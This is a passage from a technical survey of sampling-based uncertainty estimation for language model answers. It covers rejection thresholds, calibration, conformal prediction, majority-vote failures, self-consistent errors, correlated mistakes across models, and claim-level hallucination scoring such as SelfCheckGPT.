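Other ways of choosing were less stable as the batch grew. Selecting the response with the most confident token probabilities raised Llama's accuracy on MATH500 to 55.0% with 16 samples, but lowered it to 51.7% with 256, worse than choosing at random. Asking the model to pick the most consistent response did well with small batches. With four samples, it beat clustering for Qwen on MATH500, 88.3% to 86.7%. But all the responses have to fit into one prompt, so the method stops working when they are long or numerous.

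### Setting a threshold for rejection

A system that can decline to answer returns its answer only if the confidence is at least a threshold τ. Raising τ usually makes the remaining answers more accurate but leaves more questions unanswered. For LLaMA on TriviaQA, Lin and colleagues estimate that answering only the half of the questions with the highest average Degree would raise accuracy from 62% to about 90%.

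The same τ applies to every question, so a given score should mean roughly the same thing for each. With embeddings, Degree scores can be hard to compare across questions because the background similarity between different answers varies. If it is 0.7 for one question, an answer with one vote in ten has a Degree of 0.73. If it is 0.4 for another, an answer with half the votes has a Degree of 0.70. A threshold of 0.72 would keep the first answer and reject the second.

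Geometric Suspicion uses only ranks within a batch, so a system that relies on it also needs a question-level uncertainty measure to decide whether to answer at all. Phillips and colleagues similarly suggest declining to answer when a batch is very diverse, rather than trying to find the one good answer.

The usual way to choose τ is to run the system on labelled questions and take the lowest threshold at which the remaining answers are accurate enough. If the system replaces answers before it rejects them, the scores used to choose τ should also come from selected answers, because the winner's share of the votes tends to be higher than its probability. For example, if a model gives ten answers a probability of 0.1 each, some answer will get at least three votes in a batch of ten about 60% of the time.

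Choosing a threshold from very few labels is risky. Phillips and colleagues set the threshold for their question-level score on 10% of each dataset, choosing the value with the best F1 score. For K-QA, 10% is only about 20 questions. If 18 of 20 remaining answers are correct, the estimated accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

The best threshold also depends on the cost of mistakes. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs c and declining is worth 0, the system should answer when its probability p of being correct satisfies

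p > c / (1 + c).

With c = 9, it should answer only above 90%. Applying this rule requires a probability, which a raw atypicality score doesn't provide.

### From a score to a probability

We can also use labelled answers to calibrate a score, so that its values match how often answers are correct. Histogram binning is a simple way to do this. We sort labelled answers into bins by score and replace each score with the accuracy in its bin. If 200 labelled answers have a Degree between 0.6 and 0.7 and 150 of them are correct, a new answer with a Degree of 0.65 gets a probability of 0.75.

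The standard test is the expected calibration error, which groups answers by their stated confidence and compares it with their accuracy:

ECE = Σ_ℓ (n_ℓ / n) |accuracy_ℓ − confidence_ℓ|,

where n_ℓ is the number of answers in group ℓ and n is the total. Suppose 60 answers have an average confidence of 0.9 but an accuracy of 0.8, and 40 have an average confidence of 0.5 and an accuracy of 0.55. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

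After histogram binning, Lin and colleagues found calibration errors of 0.024 to 0.038 for Degree with entailment on TriviaQA and CoQA, using a variant of this measure. The probabilities were therefore quite accurate on average, but a score can have a low calibration error without being useful. For LLaMA on TriviaQA, the model's own estimate of whether its answer was correct had an error of 0.043 after binning but an AUROC of only 0.59. A system that assigned every answer the model's overall accuracy would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

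A calibrated probability is also an average over the labelled questions. Answers assigned a probability of 0.75 may be correct 90% of the time on geography questions and 60% of the time on medical ones. If users ask a larger share of medical questions than the calibration set contains, the stated probabilities will be too high on average.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers and guarantees that it contains a correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The size of the set indicates how uncertain the system is. The method can use any atypicality score, and for multiple-choice questions it works as follows:

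1. Take 99 labelled questions, sample a batch for each, and compute the atypicality score of the correct option. With vote share, the score is 1 minus the fraction of votes for that option.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new question, return every option whose atypicality score is at most this threshold.

The guarantee requires the new question to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, so that its correct option is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. The guarantee still holds if the score is poor, but the result can be useless. For example, if ten or more of the labelled questions have a correct option with no votes, the threshold is 1 and the system returns every option.

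Open-ended questions have no complete list of options to return. A set drawn from the batch can't contain a correct answer if the model never sampled one, so a 90% guarantee may be impossible with a fixed number of samples. The guarantee also relies on exchangeability, which fails if users start asking different kinds of questions or the provider changes the model after calibration.

Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over questions. If 80% of the questions are easy and 20% are hard, the sets could contain a correct answer for 97.5% of the easy ones and only 60% of the hard ones.

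### Combining several scores

Someone who has labelled questions for calibration can also use them to train a classifier on several scores at once. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, did this to predict whether a model's low-temperature answer is correct. Their classifier receives three kinds of information:

- scores from 20 other answers sampled at temperature 1, including semantic entropy and the average Degree of the batch
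- the model's own stated probability that its answer is correct
- the model's record on the 20 most similar questions in a labelled reference set, together with how similar those questions are

They tried logistic regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and used whichever had the higher AUROC. The table shows the pooled AUROC for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smallest version. The sampling column gives the best sampling score for each dataset.

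| Model and dataset | Model's own estimate | Best sampling score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, CommonsenseQA | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.770 |
| GPT-4.1, Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.774 |
| GPT-4.1, SciQ | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.911 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.782 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, CommonsenseQA | 0.626 | 0.693 | 0.710 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, Natural Questions | 0.734 | 0.751 | 0.790 |
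| GPT-4.1-nano, SciQ | 0.769 | 0.719 | 0.843 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, SimpleQA | 0.644 | 0.725 | 0.755 |

The combined confidence was best in all eight of these cases and in three of four with GPT-4.1-mini, falling short by 0.004 in the fourth. It usually improved on the better single score by 0.01 to 0.07. The two sources complement each other, since the model's own estimate was more informative on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, and sampling was more informative on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

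The combined confidence was also well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of at most 0.04 for all three models. GPT-4.1's own estimates had errors of more than 0.3 on Natural Questions and SimpleQA. Rescaling them with a single fitted constant almost removed the error on Natural Questions but left an error of 0.18 on SimpleQA.

However, the sampling scores in this study are all question-level. They measure how much the 20 samples disagree, without using the low-temperature answer whose correctness the classifier predicts. If that answer is "Lyon" and 18 of the 20 samples are "Paris", the scores make the question look easy and "Lyon" look reliable. Mbacke and colleagues did not test adding the Degree of the low-temperature answer relative to the 20 samples, which might catch such cases and would need no further calls to the model.

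### The cost of a score

Generating the batch usually takes most of the compute. A default answer plus 20 samples takes 21 generations instead of one. The compute needed to compare the samples depends on the similarity function. For n different answers, an embedding model runs n times and an NLI classifier runs n(n − 1) times.

| Answers | Runs of the embedding model | Runs of the NLI classifier |
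|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 20 | 20 | 380 |
| 256 | 256 | 65,280 |

At the speed Lin and colleagues measured, the NLI classifier would need more than two minutes for 256 different answers. When answers are short, comparing each distinct text only once considerably reduces the number of comparisons. Our example batch of six "Paris", three "Lyon" and one "Marseille" needs 6 instead of 90. Long answers rarely repeat word for word, so embeddings are more practical for large batches of them.

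Once the pairwise similarities have been calculated, extra scores take little more computation, so Mbacke and colleagues argue that one might as well compute several. They also tested a version of their classifier that takes less computation because it drops the 20 samples and uses only the model's own estimate and its record on similar questions. For GPT-4.1, this reduced the AUROC from 0.911 to 0.894 on SciQ and from 0.774 to 0.735 on Natural Questions. The samples helped most on SimpleQA, where the AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.667 without them.

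## When the unusual answer is the correct one

In the running example of six "Paris", three "Lyon" and one "Marseille", the typical answer is right because the model usually gets this question right. If Lyon were the capital, the same scores would rate most of the wrong answers as more typical than the correct ones. Whether the typical answer is correct depends on how often the model answers correctly and how its mistakes are spread across the wrong answers.

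### The condition for typicality to favour the truth

Suppose a question has one correct meaning, which the model gives with probability p, and each wrong meaning k has probability q_k. In a large batch, the vote share of a correct answer is about p. A randomly chosen wrong answer has meaning k with probability q_k/(1 − p), and its vote share is then about q_k. The average vote share of the wrong answers is therefore Σ q_k²/(1 − p), and correct answers have the higher expected vote share when

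p(1 − p) > Σ_k q_k².

The same condition holds in small batches, because an answer's match with itself raises both averages without changing which is higher.

With p = 0.3, the left side is 0.21. The table shows two ways to spread the other 70%.

| Wrong answers | Σ q_k² | Average vote share, wrong answers | Average vote share, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourteen, at 0.05 each | 0.035 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
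| Two, at 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.30 |

The model is right equally often in both cases, but the score works only in the first. In the second, the batch from the running example with Lyon as the capital, the score reverses and rates correct answers as more atypical than wrong ones.

If there are m equally common wrong meanings, the condition becomes m > (1 − p)/p. This requires at least three wrong meanings when p is 0.3 and at least ten when p is 0.1. If p is above one half, the condition always holds, because Σ q_k² can't exceed (1 − p)².

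A correct answer that appears in a minority of samples can therefore still be the most typical one, and the condition holds whenever it is. But the condition can also hold when a wrong answer is the most typical. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.3, one wrong answer has 0.35 and seven others have 0.05 each. A sampled wrong answer then has an average vote share of 0.2, which is below the correct answer's 0.3, but a majority vote would usually return the wrong answer with probability 0.35.

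With graded similarity, scattered mistakes can also have the same effect as one large cluster. Suppose the fourteen wrong answers are neighbouring dates with a similarity of 0.6 to each other, and the correct date is from another century and has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. The expected Degree is 0.44 for the correct answer and 0.50 for each wrong one, so the ranking reverses even though the correct answer is six times as common as any other.

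### What a vote does to hard questions

As the batch grows, a vote converges on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that accuracy then levels off at the fraction of problems whose most common answer is correct.

Voting among samples can lower accuracy on most problems while raising the average. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, on 198 hard science problems. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, but it lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the problems for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

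The sizes of the gains and losses fit the condition above. An answer that loses the vote usually has a probability below one half, so voting can't lower accuracy by much more than 50 points on any problem. The worst losses were 47 and 46 points. The largest gains were 66 and 70 points. A gain of 70 points requires a single sample to be right at most 30% of the time, so the correct answer sometimes wins the vote even though most samples are wrong.

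There is little to gain from choosing an unusual answer when the majority looks suspicious. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) tested three models on 150 questions with 16 responses each. The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and the correct answer appeared among the responses in 87.7%. Choosing a different response from the same batch could therefore correct only 43% of the wrong votes, which would add at most 9.3 percentage points. A rule that made half of those corrections would lose the whole benefit if it also replaced 6% of the correct votes with wrong answers.

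### Where the reversal appears

Phillips and colleagues looked for the reversal in their data. They expected wrong answers to lie in sparser regions and nearer the edge of the batch. They took questions where the temperature-zero answer was wrong but the batch contained at least one correct answer, and grouped the batches by their share of wrong answers.

When at most half of the answers were wrong, the six candidate measures described earlier tended to rate wrong answers as more atypical than correct ones. Between one half and three-quarters, most gave no clear result, and centroid distance already tended to rate the correct answers as more atypical. Above three-quarters, all six did, and the correct answers tended to be the isolated ones at the edge.

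A batch of 20 in this last group has at most four correct answers. If there is only one, it has the lowest possible vote share. If there are four, the correct answer has the largest vote share only if the 16 wrong answers are spread so widely that no wrong meaning appears more than three times. The reversal suggests that the mistakes usually weren't spread that widely.

Centroid distance may reverse earlier because it depends on the whole batch. If seven correct answers match, each has five close neighbours regardless of the other thirteen answers. But if the wrong answers resemble one another, they shift the centroid towards them.

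The default answer to each of these questions was wrong, so the test shows where the scores fail but not how often a user would encounter such a batch.

### Why a tiny p-value doesn't mean a large effect

Phillips and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for batches where at most half of the answers were wrong, but they don't report effect sizes. The p-values are this small partly because there were so many answers. With about 30,000 correct and 30,000 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.55 would be enough to reach 10⁻¹⁰⁰. With 5,000 of each, the AUROC would have to be about 0.62.

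Like a pooled AUROC, the test can show an effect that is absent within every batch. Suppose one batch has 19 correct answers and one wrong one, all at distance 0.2 from their neighbours, and another has 15 correct and five wrong, all at distance 0.6. Distance can't help choose an answer within either batch. But most of the wrong answers come from the more spread-out batch, so the pooled AUROC is 0.70. With 150 such pairs of batches, the test would give a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

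### When every sample repeats the same mistake

If all the samples give the same wrong answer, that answer has a vote share of 1 and there is nothing better to select. Phillips and colleagues call this being "confidently wrong", and write that, to their knowledge, no method that uses only the model's output has solved it.

Across the 16 combinations of model and dataset, Geometric Suspicion reduced errors more where the median share of correct samples, measured when the default answer was wrong, was higher. Random selection would show a similar pattern, because if a fifth of the samples are correct, a random choice corrects a fifth of the default answer's mistakes. The correlation therefore doesn't show how good Geometric Suspicion is, since the number of correct samples in the batch limits any score.

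In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied self-consistent errors, where the temperature-zero answer is wrong and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all have the same meaning as that answer. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. So as models improve, sampling can reveal a smaller share of their errors.

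Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the wrong answers varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent. The lower result is partly true by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors for their agreement, and a correct answer can hardly have lower entropy than an error repeated in every sample.

A larger batch sometimes includes answers that differ from the majority when a smaller one would not. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.95, all the answers agree in 36% of batches of 20 but in fewer than 1% of batches of 100. A majority vote still selects the wrong answer because the others are too few.

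### Post-training and variety

Post-training turns a model trained on raw text into one that follows instructions, often by rewarding preferred or correct answers. It can also make a model's answers to the same prompt much more alike. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers per question from TruthfulQA and grouped them by shared two-word sequences. All ten fell into one group for 1.0% of questions with the base version of Qwen3-14B, and for 28.5% with the post-trained version.

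The effect depends on the model and the training recipe. The share was 5.5% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 1.0% for Mistral-7B and 0.5% for Tulu-3, a post-trained version of Llama 3.1-8B. It also depends on how answers are grouped. In a larger test on 790 questions, the share was 40% when grouping by shared word pairs and 79% when grouping by embeddings. Liu takes the higher figure as a sign that the main measure understates the problem, but embeddings tend to place true and false answers close together, so 79% may be too high.

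The answers in a single group can be correct, so these percentages aren't error rates. Liu also reports that sampling-based uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.5 on the affected questions, which is always the result when every batch gets the same score. The average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.603 on those questions, so the probabilities still contained a little information that the sampled answers didn't.

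Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own outputs, can have a similar effect. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that this training steadily concentrated the probabilities for the first token and made sampled answers more alike in meaning and style. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) measured variety in the tokens and in the final answers separately, using 32 responses per problem for the final answers. By Liu's account, it found that training on automatically checked answers increased variety in the tokens but reduced variety in the final answers.

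The effect of this concentration depends on which answer was already most likely. Suppose training squared the probabilities and rescaled them, as a temperature of 0.5 does for a single token. In the case with fourteen scattered wrong answers, the probability of the correct answer would rise from 0.3 to 0.72. In the case with wrong answers at 0.6 and 0.1, it would fall from 0.3 to 0.20. This is a simplified picture, because real training can also change which answer is most likely.

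### Do different models make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while picking randomly among the wrong options would have produced a match 33% of the time. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, against 13% for random picks. More accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even after allowing for a shared developer and similar size.

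*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong options are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimated how tempting each option was from the other models' answers. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still agreed on wrong answers more than expected from these estimates. The average excess was about 0.14 (0 is chance and 1 is the maximum), both for the pairs whose writing was closest in meaning and for those whose writing was furthest apart.

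### Agreement caused by the prompt

Retrieval-augmented generation adds documents from a search to the prompt, so all the samples depend on the same documents. If a document contains the false claim that the French capital has moved to Lyon, the model may answer "Lyon" ten times. That agreement reflects the document's influence on the model rather than the model's own knowledge.

*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) measured how documents change uncertainty in two older models with 7 billion parameters. The table shows average question-level uncertainty on PopQA, a set of factual questions, calculated from the Degree of ten samples.

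| Document in the prompt | Llama 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Irrelevant | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Found by keyword search | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Relevant, chosen by hand | 0.05 | 0.03 |

For Mistral, an irrelevant document produced almost as much agreement as a relevant one. But when an irrelevant document left Llama's answer unchanged, uncertainty rose slightly on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

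The more worrying cases are those where Llama answered correctly without a document and incorrectly with one. With one search method, average uncertainty in these cases fell from 0.32 to 0.12, when it should have risen. Soudani and colleagues didn't test deliberately misleading documents, but the result shows that a document can make a model both wrong and more consistent.

One proposed correction multiplies the uncertainty by k₄ − α, where α is a weighted sum of whether the model gives the same answer with and without the document, whether the document supports the answer given without it, and whether the document supports the answer given with it. With a separate fact-checking model judging support, the correction raised the AUROC of Eccentricity from 0.62 to 0.71 on PopQA and from 0.68 to 0.75 on TriviaQA.

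The correction assumes that the document is true. The weight on whether the document supports the new answer is 0.90, the other two weights are 0.05 each, and k₄ is 1.20. If a false document changes the answer from "Paris" to "Lyon", the multiplier is 1.20 − 0.90 = 0.30. If the model keeps "Paris" despite the document, the multiplier is 1.20 − 0.05 = 1.15. The method would therefore make the wrong answer look more certain and the correct one less certain. When the source is doubtful, sampling another batch without the document and comparing the two batches would make more sense.

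### Questions with many valid answers

When a question has several correct meanings, being right most of the time no longer guarantees that typicality favours the truth. If they have probabilities p_j that add up to P, correct answers have the higher expected vote share when

Σ_j p_j² / P > Σ_k q_k² / (1 − P).

Suppose we ask for any city in France, and the model gives ten different correct answers with probability 0.08 each and "Geneva" with probability 0.2. Although 80% of the answers are correct, "Geneva" is the most common one. A similarity function based on non-contradiction would stop penalising valid answers for differing from each other, but it would probably also treat "Geneva" as compatible with the rest, so it wouldn't help find the mistake.

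For creative requests, an unusual answer may not be a mistake. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) asked models for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and measured how much the setting and other features varied. Instruction-tuned models produced much less variety than base models, and larger instruction-tuned models mostly produced less than smaller ones. If nine of ten stories are set in a forest and one in a railway station, a high atypicality score for the railway station story shows only that the model rarely uses that setting.

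Comparing the story with other models' stories may make little difference. On 100 open-ended prompts, Tieman and Markou found average cosine similarities of 0.61 to 0.84 between different models' responses.

### Checking the question first

Phillips and colleagues advise declining when a batch is very diverse. They didn't test whether this avoids the reversal, and it may filter out the wrong questions.

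In the two cases with p = 0.3, the entropy is 3.5 bits with fourteen scattered wrong answers and 1.3 bits with two wrong answers that have probabilities 0.6 and 0.1. An entropy threshold between these values would reject the first question, where the most typical answer is correct, and accept the second, where it is wrong. A batch in which every sample gives the same wrong answer has an entropy of 0, so it would pass any threshold. Filtering by entropy can still raise overall accuracy by rejecting hard questions, but it doesn't show which of the remaining batches have a wrong majority.

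### Rephrasing the prompt or asking another model

Rephrasing the question several times and combining the answers could expose a mistake that depends on the wording. If the model gives "Lyon" only when the question mentions a famous silk industry, a version without that detail may produce "Paris". But if the model has learned a false fact, it will probably give the same wrong answer to every version. Tan and colleagues didn't test rephrasing on self-consistent errors, so their results don't show how often it would help.

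We can also compute the same scores by comparing the target with samples from another model, which has different weights. The evidence is mixed on whether different models make different errors. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. In contrast, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

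These figures are compatible because the 87% covers only models that were wrong, while the 9.6% also includes questions that the second model got right. For example, if the second model were wrong on 16% of the questions and chose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the overlap would be 9.6%. Llama 3.1-70B is also five times the size of the Qwen model, so it may have answered more questions correctly.

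Adding many weaker models to a vote can make it worse. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the Colombian law questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. It seems better to use one strong model than a crowd, preferably one that makes different mistakes. Tieman and Markou found about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers among the pairs of models whose texts shared the least structure, measured by how well the texts compress together. This is a correlation, and they didn't test whether choosing models this way improves a vote.

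### Probes of internal states

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Tan and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden states at an answer's last token to predict whether the answer was correct. They trained a second probe on the hidden states of another model, the verifier, as it processed the same answer. They then took a weighted average of the two predictions, choosing the weight on validation data.

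The table shows the range of AUROC values over four models and two datasets.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Errors that varied between samples |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
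| Probe with verifier, same dataset | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |
| Probe with verifier, other dataset | 0.79–0.88 | 0.89–0.95 |

Probes with a verifier did best on self-consistent errors, and they still worked fairly well when trained on one dataset and tested on the other. They also need only one pass through the verifier, whereas Tan and colleagues estimate that comparing samples from two models takes 10 to 20 extra generations per question.

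Much of the improvement may come from the extra knowledge stored in the verifier. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the SciQ science questions, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on Llama 3.1-70B alone reached 0.874, and combining the two probes raised this only to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best weight on the original model's probe was zero.

The method may not need the answering model's hidden states, so it could work for a proprietary model as long as the verifier is open. However, training the probe requires answers labelled as correct or wrong.

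## Long answers: scoring sentences and claims

A short answer is usually either right or wrong, but a long one can contain both true and false claims. If a biography makes nineteen true claims and one false one, a single score for the whole text can't show which claim is false and may not show that anything is wrong.

Suppose every other biography in the batch makes the same twenty true claims. We measure the similarity of two biographies by dividing the number of claims they share by the number of distinct claims they make between them. A biography that gets one of the twenty wrong shares 19 of 21 claims with each of the others, so its similarity to them is 0.90. A shorter biography that makes only ten of the claims has a similarity of 0.50, so it looks far more unusual even though it contains no mistakes.

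Embeddings have a similar problem. Turning a biography into a bulleted list could easily move its vector further than changing a date would. Phillips and colleagues use one vector per answer, even for the long medical answers in K-QA. Their score can help choose among answers, but it can't identify a wrong sentence in the chosen answer.

### Scoring each claim separately

The alternative is to score the parts of an answer:

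1. Split the target into sentences with a simple program, or into claims with a language model. A claim is a single piece of information, so "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" contains two.
2. Test each claim s against each of the m other answers y_1, …, y_m, for example with an NLI classifier.
3. Average the results to get the claim's confidence,

c(s) = (1/m) Σ_j η(y_j, s),

where η(y_j, s) can be the probability that answer y_j entails the claim. The claim's atypicality score is 1 − c(s).

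With a yes-or-no test, c(s) is the fraction of the other answers that support the claim. This is Degree with a claim as the target, except that the comparison goes only from answer to claim. A short claim can't entail a long biography, so averaging the two directions would make no sense.

Checking a biography's 25 claims against ten other answers takes 250 comparisons. If the other answers were also split into about 25 claims each, checking the biography's claims against all of those would take about 6,250. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) left that version out of their comparison of methods in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* because it required too much computation.

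### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, introduced an early method of this kind, which scores sentences. They generate the answer to be checked at temperature 0 and 20 others at temperature 1. Each sentence then gets a score that is high when the other answers don't agree with it. They tried five ways of measuring agreement:

- BERTScore compares two texts by matching the embeddings of their words. The sentence's score is 1 minus its average similarity to the closest sentence in each of the other answers.
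- In the question-answering version, one model writes multiple-choice questions based on the sentence. Another answers them using the checked text, then using each of the other answers. The score depends on how often the results differ.
- The word-count version estimates how common each word is across all the answers. The score is the negative log-probability of the sentence's rarest word.
- The NLI version averages the probability that the other answers contradict the sentence.
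- The prompting version asks a language model whether each of the other answers supports the sentence, and counts "no" as 1 and "yes" as 0.

For the test, OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Human annotators judged 27% of their 1,908 sentences accurate, 33% slightly inaccurate and 40% seriously inaccurate.

The first two columns of results show the area under the precision–recall curve, in per cent. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong sentences that the method flags. The area is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. For a random score, it equals the share of wrong sentences in the data. The last column shows the correlation between each passage's average sentence score and human ratings.

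| Method | All inaccurate sentences | Serious errors in partly sound passages | Correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.0 | 29.7 | – |
| GPT-3's average token log-probability | 83.2 | 38.9 | 0.57 |
| BERTScore | 82.0 | 46.0 | 0.58 |
| Question answering | 84.3 | 40.1 | 0.61 |
| Rarest word | 85.6 | 41.0 | 0.65 |
| NLI | 92.5 | 45.2 | 0.74 |
| Prompting | 93.4 | 53.2 | 0.78 |

The 93.4% for prompting is less impressive than it looks, because almost three-quarters of the sentences were wrong. Some passages were also entirely made up, so a score could get a good result by flagging passages about people GPT-3 had no information on. The second column excludes those passages and counts only serious errors, which lowers the best result to 53.2%.

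Manakul and colleagues also replaced the 20 other answers with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. With the prompting method, this barely changed the result for all inaccurate sentences (93.6%) but raised the result for serious errors in partly sound passages to 65.3%. The other answers were therefore a good substitute for a reference text in the easier test, but a much poorer one in the harder test.

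Fewer samples may be enough. With four other answers instead of 20, the correlation for passages fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

### Claims and answers as a graph

A sentence can mix true and false information, so later methods mostly score claims. *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to split several answers into claims, merge the claims that mean the same, and check which answers entail each one. The result is a bipartite graph, a network of claims and answers whose only lines connect answers to the claims they entail.

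The number of lines at a claim, its degree, is the number of answers that support it. Jiang and colleagues also tried measures that take the rest of the graph into account. The most successful was closeness centrality,

closeness(v) = (N − 1) / Σ_u d(v, u),

where N is the number of points in the graph and d(v, u) is the number of lines on the shortest path from v to u. (They use an adjusted formula when the graph falls into separate pieces.) A claim is central if it is only a few steps from everything else.

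Suppose five short biographies of an invented scientist contain three different claims.

| Claim | Answers that support it | Support | Sum of distances | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in Lyon | 1, 2, 3 | 0.6 | 17 | 7/17 = 0.41 |
| She studied chemistry | 3, 4 | 0.4 | 15 | 7/15 = 0.47 |
| She won a medal in 1932 | 4, 5 | 0.4 | 21 | 7/21 = 0.33 |

The medal claim is one step from answers 4 and 5, two from the chemistry claim, three from answer 3, four from the birthplace claim, and five from answers 1 and 2. These distances add up to 21 steps.

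The chemistry and medal claims have equal support, but closeness ranks chemistry higher because it appears with the birthplace in answer 3. Jiang and colleagues hope to exploit this kind of difference, and they found that false claims tend to lie further from the other claims. However, closeness also ranks chemistry above the birthplace, even though more answers support the birthplace, only because chemistry is in the middle of the chain. Such reversals are probably less common in real graphs, which have many more claims and lines.

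Jiang and colleagues tested the measures on biographies and on paragraphs about subjects from PopQA, with 100 subjects from each dataset. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the claims by comparing them with Wikipedia. The table shows the AUROC for distinguishing true claims from false ones using ten answers per subject.

| Model (support / closeness) | Biographies | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.852 / 0.898 | 0.789 / 0.809 |
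| GPT-4 | 0.839 / 0.855 | 0.771 / 0.800 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.829 / 0.867 | 0.756 / 0.784 |

Closeness is better in every case, by 0.02 to 0.05. Some of this gain may come from breaking ties, because ten yes-or-no judgements allow only eleven levels of support. Adding the model's stated confidence in each claim also breaks ties. It raised the AUROC for GPT-3.5 on biographies from 0.852 to 0.879 but made almost no difference for GPT-4.

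The graph's advantage almost disappeared when Bouchard and colleagues tested five newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, on 500 biographies and 400 topics in science and geography. In all ten combinations of model and dataset, average entailment either had the highest AUROC or came within 0.01 of it. They used NLI probabilities instead of yes-or-no judgements, which probably left few ties for the graph to break. With ten samples, the graph also takes about 31 language-model generations per answer, compared with 11 for average entailment, so the extra computation is hard to justify.

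Splitting answers into claims worked better than splitting them into sentences. The best AUROC for each combination ranged from 0.67 to 0.80 for claims and from 0.57 to 0.72 for sentences.

### When the other answers don't mention a claim

A claim can lack support because the other answers contradict it or because they don't mention it. If they don't mention it, the claim could be made up, or it could be a true but optional detail. The table shows four claims, each compared with ten other answers by a perfect NLI classifier.

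| Claim | Support it | Don't mention it | Contradict it | Average entailment | Average non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and well known | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| False, where the others give the right date | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| True but optional | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| False and rarely mentioned | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

When another sample doesn't mention a claim, entailment scoring counts that against the claim, while non-contradiction scoring counts it as agreement. Comparing the two scores distinguishes the second claim from the third, but these counts cannot distinguish the third from the fourth.

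Another option is to leave out the neutral probability and use

p_e / (p_e + p_c),

which Bouchard and colleagues call contrasted entailment. The NLI version of SelfCheckGPT uses 1 minus this value. The trouble is that when an answer doesn't mention the claim, p_e and p_c are both tiny, and their ratio may be mostly noise. If p_e is 0.02 and p_c is 0.01, the score is 0.67. If the two are swapped, it is 0.33. An answer that is 97% neutral can therefore count as moderate evidence in either direction.

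In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, plain entailment beat both alternatives in all ten combinations. A claim's absence from other samples therefore seems to be useful evidence against it, at least on average. This is likely because a model invents different details each time, so other samples rarely contradict an invented detail directly.

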